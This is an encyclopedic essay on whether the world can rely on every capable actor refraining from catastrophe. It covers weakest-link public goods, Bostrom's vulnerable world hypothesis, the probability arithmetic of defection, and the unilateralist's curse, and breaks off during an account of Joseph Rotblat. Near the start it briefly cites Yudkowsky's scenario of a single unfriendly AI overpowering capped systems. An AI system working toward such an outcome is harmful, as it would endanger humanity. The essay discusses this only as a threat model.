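# Can the world rely on every actor holding back from causing a global catastrophe?

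## Safety that depends on everyone holding back

Global warming results from the actions of billions of people. One driver's exhaust makes no measurable difference to it, and if a tenth of the world's drivers refuse to change, the rest can still slow it down. But a single group could deliberately start a pandemic, and everyone else's restraint would not stop it.

Universal restraint means that every actor able to cause a given harm refrains from causing it. If nothing else prevents the harm, people are safe only if restraint is universal. The actors may be states, companies, laboratories or individuals. The best-known case that roughly fits is nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Because of advances in biotechnology and artificial intelligence, some researchers expect more such situations, each with more actors. Many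 who study global risks think universal restraint is fragile, for reasons ranging from simple probability calculations to the effects of fear. Others point to the eighty-one years without a nuclear attack and think restraint is more reliable than those calculations suggest.

### Plans that one defector can defeat

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to get a specific task done. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations, to behave in a particular way. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, because a single defector or a small group can catastrophically defeat it.

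He thought local strategies were generally the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than pushing through a global political change. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed with decades of work and some luck, though he warned that history books mostly cover the movements that succeeded. He called unanimous strategies "unworkable" and noted that people propose them anyway.

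Yudkowsky argued for this three pages later, in a scenario about AI. In the scenario, a single AI system could destroy humanity whatever friendlier systems did to protect it, and nothing could prevent researchers from building one system after another. Humanity is then like someone dealing cards from a deck, who "will eventually deal out the ace of clubs". Yudkowsky thought this balance of abilities unlikely, but he applied the same reasoning to a proposal for building AI systems that choose to stay below a fixed level of ability. He wrote that these systems would make no difference unless they could stop the ones that weren't capped.

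The card deck makes his conclusion look a little stronger than it is. A dealer who puts no cards back must turn up the ace by the fifty-second card, but human conduct comes with no such guarantee. If every year carries the same small chance of disaster, disaster is close to certain over a long enough run, but if the chance shrinks fast enough from year to year, disaster may never come. "Eventually" could also mean a long time from now, and an arrangement that will fail at some point in the next ten thousand years might be sensible to rely on for thirty, provided that something better can replace it by then. The analogy therefore supports a narrower claim than "unworkable", namely that people cannot rely on restraint indefinitely when one act is enough to cause disaster and the opportunities never stop coming, unless the danger keeps falling.

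Yudkowsky applied this division to technology policy. He classed speeding up a desirable technology as a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one as a difficult majoritarian strategy, and said that halting one altogether tends to require unanimity. He added that a majoritarian strategy works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. For AI, he argued, whether a single defector can do so depends on which designs are possible, and people can no more decide that than they can decide the speed of light. Whether or not he is right about AI, this view is too fatalistic about dangers in general, because the damage that one person with a pathogen can do depends in part on vaccines and hospitals, which people can provide.

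### Weakest links

Economists came to a similar distinction through the study of public goods, meaning things that benefit everybody whether or not they helped to pay. The usual assumption had been that a community gets the sum of what its members put in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. Under his weakest-link rule the community gets only the smallest individual contribution, which Hirshleifer (1985), in a published correction to the paper, wrote as

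X = min xᵢ

where X is the amount available to everyone and xᵢ is what person i contributes. Under the best-shot rule the community gets the largest contribution instead. Picture four farmers behind a sea dyke, each of whom keeps up one stretch of it. Three build to a height of three metres and the fourth to one metre, so all four have protection against one metre of water. If the same farmers were looking for a cure for a crop disease, the best researcher among them could save everybody's harvest while the others did nothing.

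In a weakest-link problem, the least cooperative actor determines the result for everyone. Universal restraint is an extreme version because each actor contributes by not acting, and either holds back or does not.

Scott Barrett of Johns Hopkins University used the same scheme to sort problems shared by states, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One country, or a few together, can build a particle collider and supply the knowledge to all. Progress against climate change depends on countries' combined efforts. Eradicating a disease requires every country to take part, and there is no world government to compel a country that refuses. Barrett thought a treaty might be the wrong tool for goods of this type because they require universal participation.

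He also described China as a weak link in the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, so other countries could not prepare, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. China's silence broke no rule, because the international health regulations of the time required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

Still, the world did eradicate smallpox, which is some evidence against calling reliance on universal cooperation "unworkable". The preface to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume suggests that success may have depended on a break in Sudan's long civil war. But eradication requires universal cooperation only until the last case, after which countries can stop vaccinating against the disease. Restraint has to continue year after year, both from the actors who can already cause a catastrophe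 and from any who gain that capability later.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) reasoned that people should free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. At the dyke, a farmer who neglects his own stretch floods his own fields, and no neighbour's extra work can make up for it. The finding is reassuring about lazy and selfish actors, but it has little bearing on an actor who wants a catastrophe or has misjudged the risk of one.

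### Many actors, or a few strong ones

The danger from actors like these depends on who holds the destructive capability and what reasons they have to use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified such dangers along these lines in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which he takes to be the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Actors also have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing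 so badly harmed them.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. This is a usable threshold for "global catastrophe", and it is well short of human extinction.

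In a Type-1 vulnerability, many people gain the means to cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Nearly everyone would have refrained, but he argues that for almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people will choose it. Suppose that a hundred million people had the means and all but one in a million of them refrained. A hundred people would still go ahead, and each could destroy a city. Even that much restraint would not be enough, so for practical purposes everybody has to hold back. If a single success by a single group could kill billions, everybody has to hold back without exception.

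A Type-2a vulnerability involves a few strong actors with reasons to strike. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which the side that attacked first would have survived almost unharmed and the other would have been destroyed. Fear of being attacked first would be motive enough for either side to strike. He observes that a handful of actors able to launch a first strike would be no great worry if only one in a million such actors would do so. The danger is greater when an ordinary leader in that position would have ordinary reasons to launch, because safety then depends on every one of those actors resisting those reasons.

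In a Type-2b case, many small harms add up to a disaster, as in a version of global warming several times worse than the real one. No single actor can cause the disaster, and the world can tolerate some who carry on as before, as long as most hold back. "Most" has to be measured by share of the harm rather than by number of actors. Barrett judged that the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, would make no material difference to the concentration of those gases in the air without the United States. Even so, the damage grows roughly in step with the number and size of the defectors, and there is time to see it growing.

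(Bostrom adds a Type-0, a technology with a hidden flaw that causes devastation by accident. Restraint has little to do with it, since even well-coordinated actors would choose to go ahead, in the belief that the benefits outweighed the costs.)

In Yudkowsky's terms, a majoritarian strategy can work against a Type-2b danger, but only unanimous strategies can work against Type-1 and Type-2a dangers while the semi-anarchic condition lasts and restraint is the only protection.

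### What "relied on" means

A defection is an act by one actor that breaks the restraint, whether from malice, self-interest, fear or error. The term does not imply blame, so it covers an officer who launches a missile because of a faulty radar reading as well as a fanatic. A breach is a defection that nobody stops in time.

Most of the disagreement is about five quantities. N is the number of capable actors, p is the chance that each of them defects in a given year, and T is the number of years restraint has to last. q is the chance that somebody stops an attempted defection, and c is the chance that a breach grows into a global catastrophe. Bostrom's Type-1 combines a very large N with a tiny p, while in Type-2a N is small and p is uncomfortably high. In Yudkowsky's card deck, q is zero, c is one and T is unlimited.

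None of these is easy to measure, and using a single p for all actors is a simplification, because actors differ and react to one another. T can also vary, since in Bostrom's account a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous capability and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or the capability is lost. If neither of those happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

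A claim that people can rely on restraint should state how likely it is to hold over a given period. Yudkowsky notes elsewhere in his chapter that engineers are similarly specific about bridges, saying that a bridge will carry vehicles of up to thirty tons rather than that it is strong. "There is a 99 per cent chance that no one will defect successfully in the next fifty years" has the right form, and people can argue about whether it is true. "Responsible governments would never do it" gives neither a probability nor a period. Both are needed, because a 99 per cent chance of getting through each single year comes to only about 60 per cent over fifty years. How high the probability ought to be depends on how bad the failure would be and on the drawbacks of the alternatives.

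Nuclear weapons are a mixed case by these measures. N is small because the material for a bomb is difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom counted nine nuclear-armed states in 2019 and wrote that no non-state group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon. Once a missile is in the air, q is low. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that no shield could deflect a nuclear explosion and that nations relied instead on a balance of terror. That balance affects p by giving an armed state a strong reason not to attack an enemy who could hit back. Scholars disagree about how much credit it deserves compared with luck or a "nuclear taboo", a moral and political norm against using the weapons first.

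The value of c is the hardest to estimate. Civilization survived the two bombs that destroyed two cities in 1945, so a single use need not be a global catastrophe. But Cold War arsenals peaked in 1986 at some 70,000 warheads, which Bostrom considers more than enough to devastate civilization. Whether one explosion leads to thousands depends on what the other nuclear-armed states do in the hours after it. All nine nuclear-armed states must hold back to prevent any use of the weapons, but the world can still avoid a global catastrophe if the first state to use them does not draw the others in.

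## How small chances of defection add up

Suppose, purely to illustrate the arithmetic, that each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 0.1 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon in any given year. Each state would go a thousand years on average before defecting, and would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through a century without doing so. But at least one of the nine would probably use a nuclear weapon within that century.

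An actor that defects with probability p in a year holds back with probability 1 − p. If the actors decide independently, the chance that all N hold back for the year is the product of their separate chances, (1 − p)^N. If every year is like the last, the chance that they all hold back for T years is (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one defection is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

If nine actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of defecting each year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one defects within a hundred years is about 59 per cent.

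Actors and years enter the formula in the same way, so nine actors over a century are as dangerous as 900 actors over one year. When p is small, the chance of at least one defection depends almost entirely on the product NpT, the expected number of defections over the whole period (0.9 in this case). Halving everyone's chance of defecting therefore leaves the risk almost unchanged if the number of capable actors also doubles.

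The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how reliable each actor must be to meet a target. The last column below gives the yearly chance of defection that each actor would have to stay under for a 99 per cent chance of a century without any defection.

| Capable actors | Chance of a defection in a century at 0.1 per cent a year each | Yearly chance needed for 99 per cent safety |
|---|---|---|
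| 1 | 10 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 9 | 59 per cent | 1 in 90,000 |
| 100 | over 99.99 per cent | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | practically certain | 1 in 10 billion |

A state with a one-in-90,000 chance of defecting each year would hold back for 90,000 years on average, about eighteen times as long as writing has existed. It is hard to see how anyone could establish a figure like that from eighty-one years of experience. The figure required for a million people is even harder to believe, because it has to hold for every one of them through illness, grief, bankruptcy and religious conversion.

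Counting each nuclear state as one actor, for a total of nine, is also open to question. Bostrom points out that many people inside one state may be able to launch a nuclear attack. He cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch extended several levels down the American chain of command, and adds that still more officers had the physical ability but not the authority. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. We can count officers instead of states, as long as p is then the chance that one officer defects. If we count states, p has to cover everyone who could act in the government's place, not just the government itself.

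### Actors who defect together

Multiplying the actors' chances of holding back is correct only if they decide independently, and states don't. They watch one another, and one crisis can involve several of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes similarly that multiplying the chances of avoiding each of several kinds of disaster doesn't generally give the chance of avoiding them all, because the disasters may overlap or share causes.

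If nine actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of defecting in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one defects is 0.9 per cent in a year and about 59 per cent over a century. If they always defected together or not at all, the chance would be only 0.1 per cent in a year and about 10 per cent over a century.

If each of the nine actors has a 0.1 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in a given year, the chance that at least one does is between 0.1 and 0.9 per cent, however they influence one another. The upper limit is the sum of the nine chances. Independence gives a figure close to that limit, so it is fair to object that it is nearly the most pessimistic assumption possible. But a year in which all nine use nuclear weapons is far worse than a year in which one does. Correlation makes a first breach less likely but raises c, the chance that a breach becomes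 a global catastrophe.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asked what it would take for anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilization, to survive forever. Backed-up data survives as long as one copy does, so the owner stores copies in different places to make their failures independent. Universal restraint, by contrast, fails if even one actor defects, so each additional independent actor makes failure more likely.

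The chance p is probably not fixed, because whatever makes actors defect together, such as a war or a false alarm, probably also makes each of them more likely to defect. Suppose that p is 0.01 per cent in a calm year and 2 per cent in a crisis, and that one year in twenty brings a crisis. Averaged over all years, p is about 0.11 per cent and the yearly chance of a defection is 0.92 per cent, both close to the original example. But about nine-tenths of that yearly chance comes from the crisis years. An estimate of p based on how governments behave in ordinary times would therefore be roughly ten times too low.

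### Hazards that fall

The formula also treats every year as equally dangerous. The hazard is the chance that the whole arrangement fails in a given year, if it has not failed before. For nine independent actors, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of defecting in a year, it is 0.9 per cent every year. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of human lifespans, explains that demographers call this quantity the "force of mortality". A person's hazard rises in old age, but an arrangement between states might become safer over time if restraint becomes habitual and safeguards improve.

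Suppose the hazard starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a fiftieth each year, to 0.98 per cent in the second year and about 0.13 per cent after a century. The arrangement then has about a 61 per cent chance of never failing. If the hazard stayed at 1 per cent, the arrangement would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and no chance of lasting for ever.

The reason is that the hazards in the first case have a finite sum. Write h₁ for the hazard in the first year, h₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of never failing is

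(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

and for a small hazard, 1 − h is almost exactly e^(−h). The whole product is therefore close to e raised to the power −(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …). If the sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to nothing. If the sum settles at some number, the product stays above zero, provided that no single year brings certain failure. In the example the hazards add up to 0.5, and e^(−0.5) is about 0.61. Eubanks expresses such cases as "years at risk": an endless future with this falling hazard is no more dangerous than fifty years at the starting rate. Statisticians sometimes refer to the share that never fails as the "cure fraction".

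An arrangement can be certain to fail eventually even if its hazard falls every year. Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent in the first year, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third, and so on. The sum of these hazards grows without limit, so the arrangement will fail at some point. That could take a very long time, because its chance of surviving the first million years is about 87 per cent.

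A danger that never goes away is a more practical worry. Any constant yearly chance of losing everything at once makes the chance of lasting for ever zero, however far the other risks fall. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet. If the hazard in the main example fell towards a floor of 0.1 per cent instead of towards zero, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 23 per cent.

The hazard also depends on the number of actors. If each actor's chance of defecting falls by 2 per cent a year while the number of actors grows by 2 per cent a year, the hazard hardly changes. A lasting peace among a fixed group of states could become steadily safer, but with a technology that keeps getting cheaper, the hazard falls only if people's conduct improves faster than the capability spreads.

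### A forecast is not a coin

Writers on nuclear risk often apply the same arithmetic to a single yearly probability for the whole world. Marginal Revolution's *What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* (2019) took a yearly probability of 1.17 per cent from Luisa Rodriguez's survey of forecasts. It calculated that a child born that year, with a life expectancy of 75 years, had a nearly 60 per cent chance of a nuclear war happening in their lifetime.

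*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating the yearly chance of war as fixed. Someone flipping a fair coin knows the odds, so a run of heads is no reason to revise them. But a forecaster who puts the chance of war at 5 per cent a year doesn't know the true rate, and should lower the estimate if forty years pass without a war. If the rate is fixed at 5 per cent, the chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.6 per cent. If the estimate starts at 5 per cent and falls as years pass without war, the chance is 17 per cent. With inputs the post's author considered more realistic, the chance of a war within the century was 76 per cent with a fixed rate and 57 per cent with a revisable one.

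Suppose that p is equally likely to be 0.2 per cent for all nine actors or zero for all nine. The average is still 0.1 per cent. The chance of a defection during the century is zero if p is zero, and about 84 per cent if p is 0.2 per cent. Averaging these two chances gives 42 per cent, well below the 59 per cent that comes from putting the average p into the formula.

This correction is sound, and it applies to any long-range figure extrapolated from a one-year guess. It doesn't make the world any safer, because revising an estimate of p doesn't change the nine actors' actual p. It also assumes that the unknown true rate stays constant. If new weapons or new actors keep changing the rate, quiet decades are weaker evidence about the next decade.

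Known differences among the actors are a separate matter from uncertainty about a rate they all share. Suppose that eight of the nine would never defect and the last has a 0.9 per cent chance of defecting each year. The chance of a defection over a century is again between 59 and 60 per cent. This risk depends almost entirely on the sum of the actors' separate chances, so the reliability of the other eight does nothing to offset the danger from the ninth.

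### The apocalyptic residual

Most people would never destroy a city, whatever the provocation, but a very few would do it at the first opportunity. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no threat of punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. The motives he has in mind include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

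The figure is a guess, and it depends heavily on which act these people are assumed to be willing to commit. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four aims that dangerous people might have, which are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Many of them, according to the chapter, have only one of these aims. Someone willing to destroy a capital he hates may not want his own town destroyed too, so the residual is presumably smaller for a weapon that kills everybody than for one that destroys a single city.

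Bostrom argues that having fewer of these few people, through better psychiatric care or less fanaticism, for example, would reduce the danger surprisingly little. He estimates that halving their number might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups, by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Let R be the number of people in the residual who get hold of the technology, and K the number who would have to use it to devastate civilization. If everyone in the residual acts, disaster follows whenever R is at least K. Halving R therefore prevents disaster only if K is between R/2 and R. If R is 1,000, halving it to 500 prevents disaster if K is 700, but not if K is 3 or 40.

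K is unknown because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, which statisticians call a log-uniform prior. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be roughly as likely to let that person kill one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. On this scale, a factor of two covers only about 0.30 of a tenfold range, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.30. Halving R prevents disaster only if K lies between R/2 and R. If R is 1,000, there are three tenfold ranges between 1 and R, so this happens in 0.30/3, or 10 per cent, of the disastrous cases. If R is a million, there are six such ranges, and the share is 5 per cent. Bostrom's estimate therefore fits a residual of between a thousand and a million capable people.

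The result depends heavily on the prior. If every value of K up to R were equally likely on a linear scale, halving the residual would halve the risk. Bostrom says only that we should "arguably" use a logarithmic prior. That prior seems reasonable when nobody has any idea how destructive the technology will be, but it would be a poor choice for a weapon whose effects experts can estimate to within a factor of three.

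The argument also assumes that the people in the residual will act. Under the compounding formula, lowering p reduces the risk much more when attempts are rare. Halving p for the nine actors, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year, lowers the chance of at least one defection in a century from 59 to 36 per cent. If p and N were large enough to produce an average of ten defections a century, halving that to five would lower the chance of at least one only from almost 100 per cent to 99.3 per cent. Bostrom's pessimism is right for a world with far more willing and able people than a catastrophe needs, but if even one attempt in a century is unlikely, making people less inclined to try is among the more useful things anyone could do.

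When a dangerous technology is new, perhaps only the staff of one kind of laboratory can use it. Bostrom thinks that screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could then noticeably reduce the risk for a few years. Halving a constant hazard also doubles the average wait before disaster, which helps if someone uses that time to build a defence.

### Sotos's short-lived civilizations

The most ambitious use of the compounding formula applies it to every civilization in the galaxy. It starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life should be common, yet nobody has found any sign of it. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) proposes that every species able to travel in space soon learns to engineer its own biology, and that one of its members then uses this knowledge to wipe out the species.

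Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned that idea into a general model with two inputs. E is the number of people or groups able to end their civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them uses that ability in a given year. They correspond to N and p. The chance that the civilization is still there after y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

from which it follows that the median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP) years and the average lifetime is less than 1/(EP).

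Suppose 100,000 people in a civilization are each able to end it. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, half of all such civilizations are gone within seven years. At one in a hundred million, the median lifetime is about 700 years. For a median of a million years, each person's yearly chance would have to be about one in 140 billion. Sotos used PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, to estimate roughly how many humans have the relevant skills. Even with what he regarded as optimistic values for each person's yearly chance, he got median lifetimes of decades to centuries.

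He also considered a version in which E, the number of capable people, grows. If it rises by 5 per cent a year, the civilization's median falls from 700 years to a little over 70.

The model is a weak forecast for humanity, mainly because of its inputs. A published genetics paper shows that its authors know something about genetics, but much more is needed to end civilization, and any error in E carries straight through to the answer. P is even harder to estimate, because nobody has observed a case to base it on. If P could plausibly be a thousand times higher or lower, so could the lifetimes. The model also assumes that the actors are independent, that E and P stay constant (apart from the version with growth), that the technology always works once someone sets it off, and that near misses change nothing. The last assumption is doubtful, because people who narrowly survived one attempt would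 surely try to make the next one harder.

The model depends even more on a constant hazard when it is used to explain the Fermi paradox. With a constant hazard, half the civilizations are left after one median lifetime, a quarter after two, and about one in 10²⁴ after eighty. Losses that severe could leave a galaxy empty. But if some civilizations reduced their hazard fast enough for its sum over all time to be finite, a fixed share of them would last indefinitely, and the explanation would fail even if that share were only 1 per cent.

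### Rare intent and failed attempts

The main objection to applying this arithmetic to individuals and small groups is that people who want to cause a catastrophe are seldom able to. *Who shapes global risk*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that very few groups usually have the power to cause a global disaster, and it considers separately the case of an actor with both the capability and the motive. Most terrorists have political aims and a population they hope to win over, so destroying the world would defeat their purpose. Those who do try something extreme tend to fail.

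The claim about intent changes p. Bostrom's figure of one in a million describes people in general, so it would be wrong to apply it unexamined to 100,000 trained specialists. At that rate, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that the group contained at least one member of the residual. But specialists have trained for years among colleagues who might notice something wrong, and they have careers to lose. If the trait were ten times rarer among them, the chance would be about 1 per cent. One could instead count as actors only those with both the skill and the wish, which makes N tiny and p large, but doing both would apply the same discount twice.

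The claim about failure leaves p alone and changes q and c instead. If the police arrest the plotters in time, that belongs to q, the chance that an attempted defection is stopped. If nobody stops them and the weapon fizzles or the outbreak dies out, that belongs to c. The chance of a global catastrophe over the whole period is then

1 − [1 − p(1 − q)c]^(NT)

provided that q and c are the same for every attempt. Suppose that a million people have the capability and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. That means about one attempt a year, and at least one within a century is practically certain. If the authorities stop nine attempts in ten, and one in a hundred of the rest grows into a global catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe over the century is about 10 per cent. This is a serious correction to Sotos's model, which has no place for an attempt that fails.

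Bostrom gives a reason not to rely too heavily on restraint. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. Neither became able to devastate a civilization, but both had the intent, along with money and recruits. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions in a single release. If such a weapon were possible in the semi-anarchic default condition, he writes, civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

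Attempts have mostly failed because the technology was difficult, which has also kept the number of capable people small. If it becomes easier, more people will be capable and a smaller share of attempts will fail, so the record of botched attempts is a poor guide to the situation that worries Bostrom and Sotos. The objection also barely applies to states, which already have working weapons and need no apocalyptic motive to use them. And the rarity of intent to cause harm doesn't protect against a capable person who does enormous harm while trying to do good.

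## Defection by well-meaning actors who misjudge

Suppose twenty countries could each cool the whole planet by releasing reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Every government studies the question honestly and wants what is best for the world. Nineteen conclude that cooling the planet this way would do more harm than good. The twentieth concludes the opposite and goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost a degree.

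Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to introduce the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning actors can take a harmful step alone, the step gets taken too often. The twentieth country meant well but still defected. Honest mistakes are harder to guard against than malice, because anybody can make one, while police and employers can look out for the few people who want to destroy civilization.

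### The most optimistic estimate decides

In the model, an act has a true value V for the world, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. None of the N agents knows V. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The act happens if at least one agent acts.

If the act is harmful, an agent holds back unless the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means larger than −V. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. One agent then holds back with probability F(−V), and all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

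P = 1 − F(−V)^N

This is the compounding formula for a single round of decisions, with 1 − F(−V) in place of p. The model also shows that p depends on how large the harm is compared with people's errors.

The table assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A value of −1 therefore means the harm is about as large as a typical error.

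| Agents able to act | Chance that someone acts if V = −1 | If V = −2 | If V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 per cent | 2 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 4 | 50 per cent | 9 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 5 | 58 per cent | 11 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| 20 | 97 per cent | 37 per cent | 3 per cent |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50 per cent with four agents when V is −1. The exact figure is 49.9 per cent.)

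The curse is strongest for moderately harmful acts, because almost everyone can see that a very harmful act is a bad idea. This is somewhat reassuring about catastrophes, but less than the last column suggests, because the model measures harm in units of typical error, and estimates of an unprecedented danger can be wildly wrong. If errors were three times as large and the harm stayed the same, an act in the last column would move to the first, and the chance that at least one of twenty agents took it would rise from 3 to 97 per cent.

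Adding more agents makes the average of their estimates more accurate. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, relies on the same effect. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they err independently, a large majority is very likely to be right. But whether the act happens depends on the highest estimate, which drifts further above the truth as the group grows. When the true value V is −1, the highest of five estimates is about 0.16 on average, and the highest of twenty is about 0.87. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

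Agents with good motives can still defect because they misjudge the act's value. The agents in the model aren't even biased, since each is as likely to underestimate that value as to overestimate it. In 1979, the American magazine *The Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which its staff had worked out themselves. They sincerely believed that secrecy about nuclear weapons was fuelling the Cold War. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism before, and each had chosen to keep it secret.

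Acting is often harder to undo than holding back, because people who hold back can change their minds later. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia before 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, partly for the hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Agents who rely on the same data and advisers will share many of their errors. As with states that defect together, this lowers the chance that at least one of them will make a mistake. But if one is wrong, the others probably are too, and asking them won't reveal the mistake.

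### Deliberating, deferring and raising the bar

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for situations where any one of several people can act alone, so that one person's misjudgment is enough for the action to happen. Under this principle, people who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the resulting bias toward action.

The simplest way to reduce this risk is for the agents to talk to each other. If the five agents in the example shared their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of taking the harmful step would fall from 58 per cent to a little over 1 per cent. But the agents may not know who the others are, and talking takes time. If the dangerous act is releasing information, discussing it with everyone concerned could spread what they ought to withhold. People also keep disagreeing after hearing the same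 facts.

Agents who still disagree can keep their opinions and let the group decide what to do. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five decide, cuts the chance of a harmful act to 16 per cent, the same as for one agent alone. A majority vote cuts it to about 3 per cent, because at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake. Where a vote is impossible, each agent can imagine how the group would vote and follow that result, though people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

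Existing laws and customs can also settle the matter, but a national law may only move the problem from individuals to countries. If each country decides for itself whether to permit an act, the most optimistic country decides for everyone. Scientists have sometimes created their own procedures. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

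A voting rule of this kind is useful even if not everybody follows it. Suppose that four of the five agents accept the result of the vote and the fifth acts on his own judgement. The chance of a harmful act is then about 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if all five accept the result and 58 per cent if each acts alone. The risk is limited because the fifth agent is also well-meaning and usually judges correctly. The rule would not give the same protection if he were determined to do harm.

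If the agents cannot communicate, each can still set a higher threshold for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold on the assumption that beneficial and harmful acts are equally common and of similar size. (V follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, as the errors do.) A lone agent should act if its estimate is above zero, but two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1.

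With four agents and a harmful act (V = −1), the higher bar cuts the chance that someone takes the act from 50 to 9 per cent. But if the act is beneficial (V = +1), the higher bar raises the chance that nobody takes it from almost nothing to 6 per cent. The right bar depends on how bad it is to take a harmful act compared with missing a beneficial one, so an act that promises a modest gain and might cause a global catastrophe would need a much higher bar.

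Requiring everyone's consent can overcorrect, because the most pessimistic agent then decides whether the act goes ahead. If five agents can each veto an act whose true value, V, is +1, the same arithmetic gives a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks it, even though it is worth doing. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are in roughly this position, although national interest explains at least some of their vetoes.

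### Rotblat and the German bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat found in Warsaw in early 1939 that a uranium nucleus gives off neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons can split further nuclei, and by February he realized that a chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might not have the same scruples.

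That spring Rotblat moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. On a visit to Warsaw in August he showed his calculations to Ludwik Wertenstein, his former professor, and asked whether he should work on a bomb. As Rotblat told it in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, Wertenstein saw nothing wrong with the general idea. Wertenstein said he would not do such work himself, but he left the decision to Rotblat's conscience.

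Days after Rotblat returned to England, Germany invaded Poland and overran it within weeks. He took his idea to Chadwick and began experiments in Liverpool late that year. Rotblat reasoned that if Hitler got the bomb, only the threat of retaliation in kind would stop him from using it.

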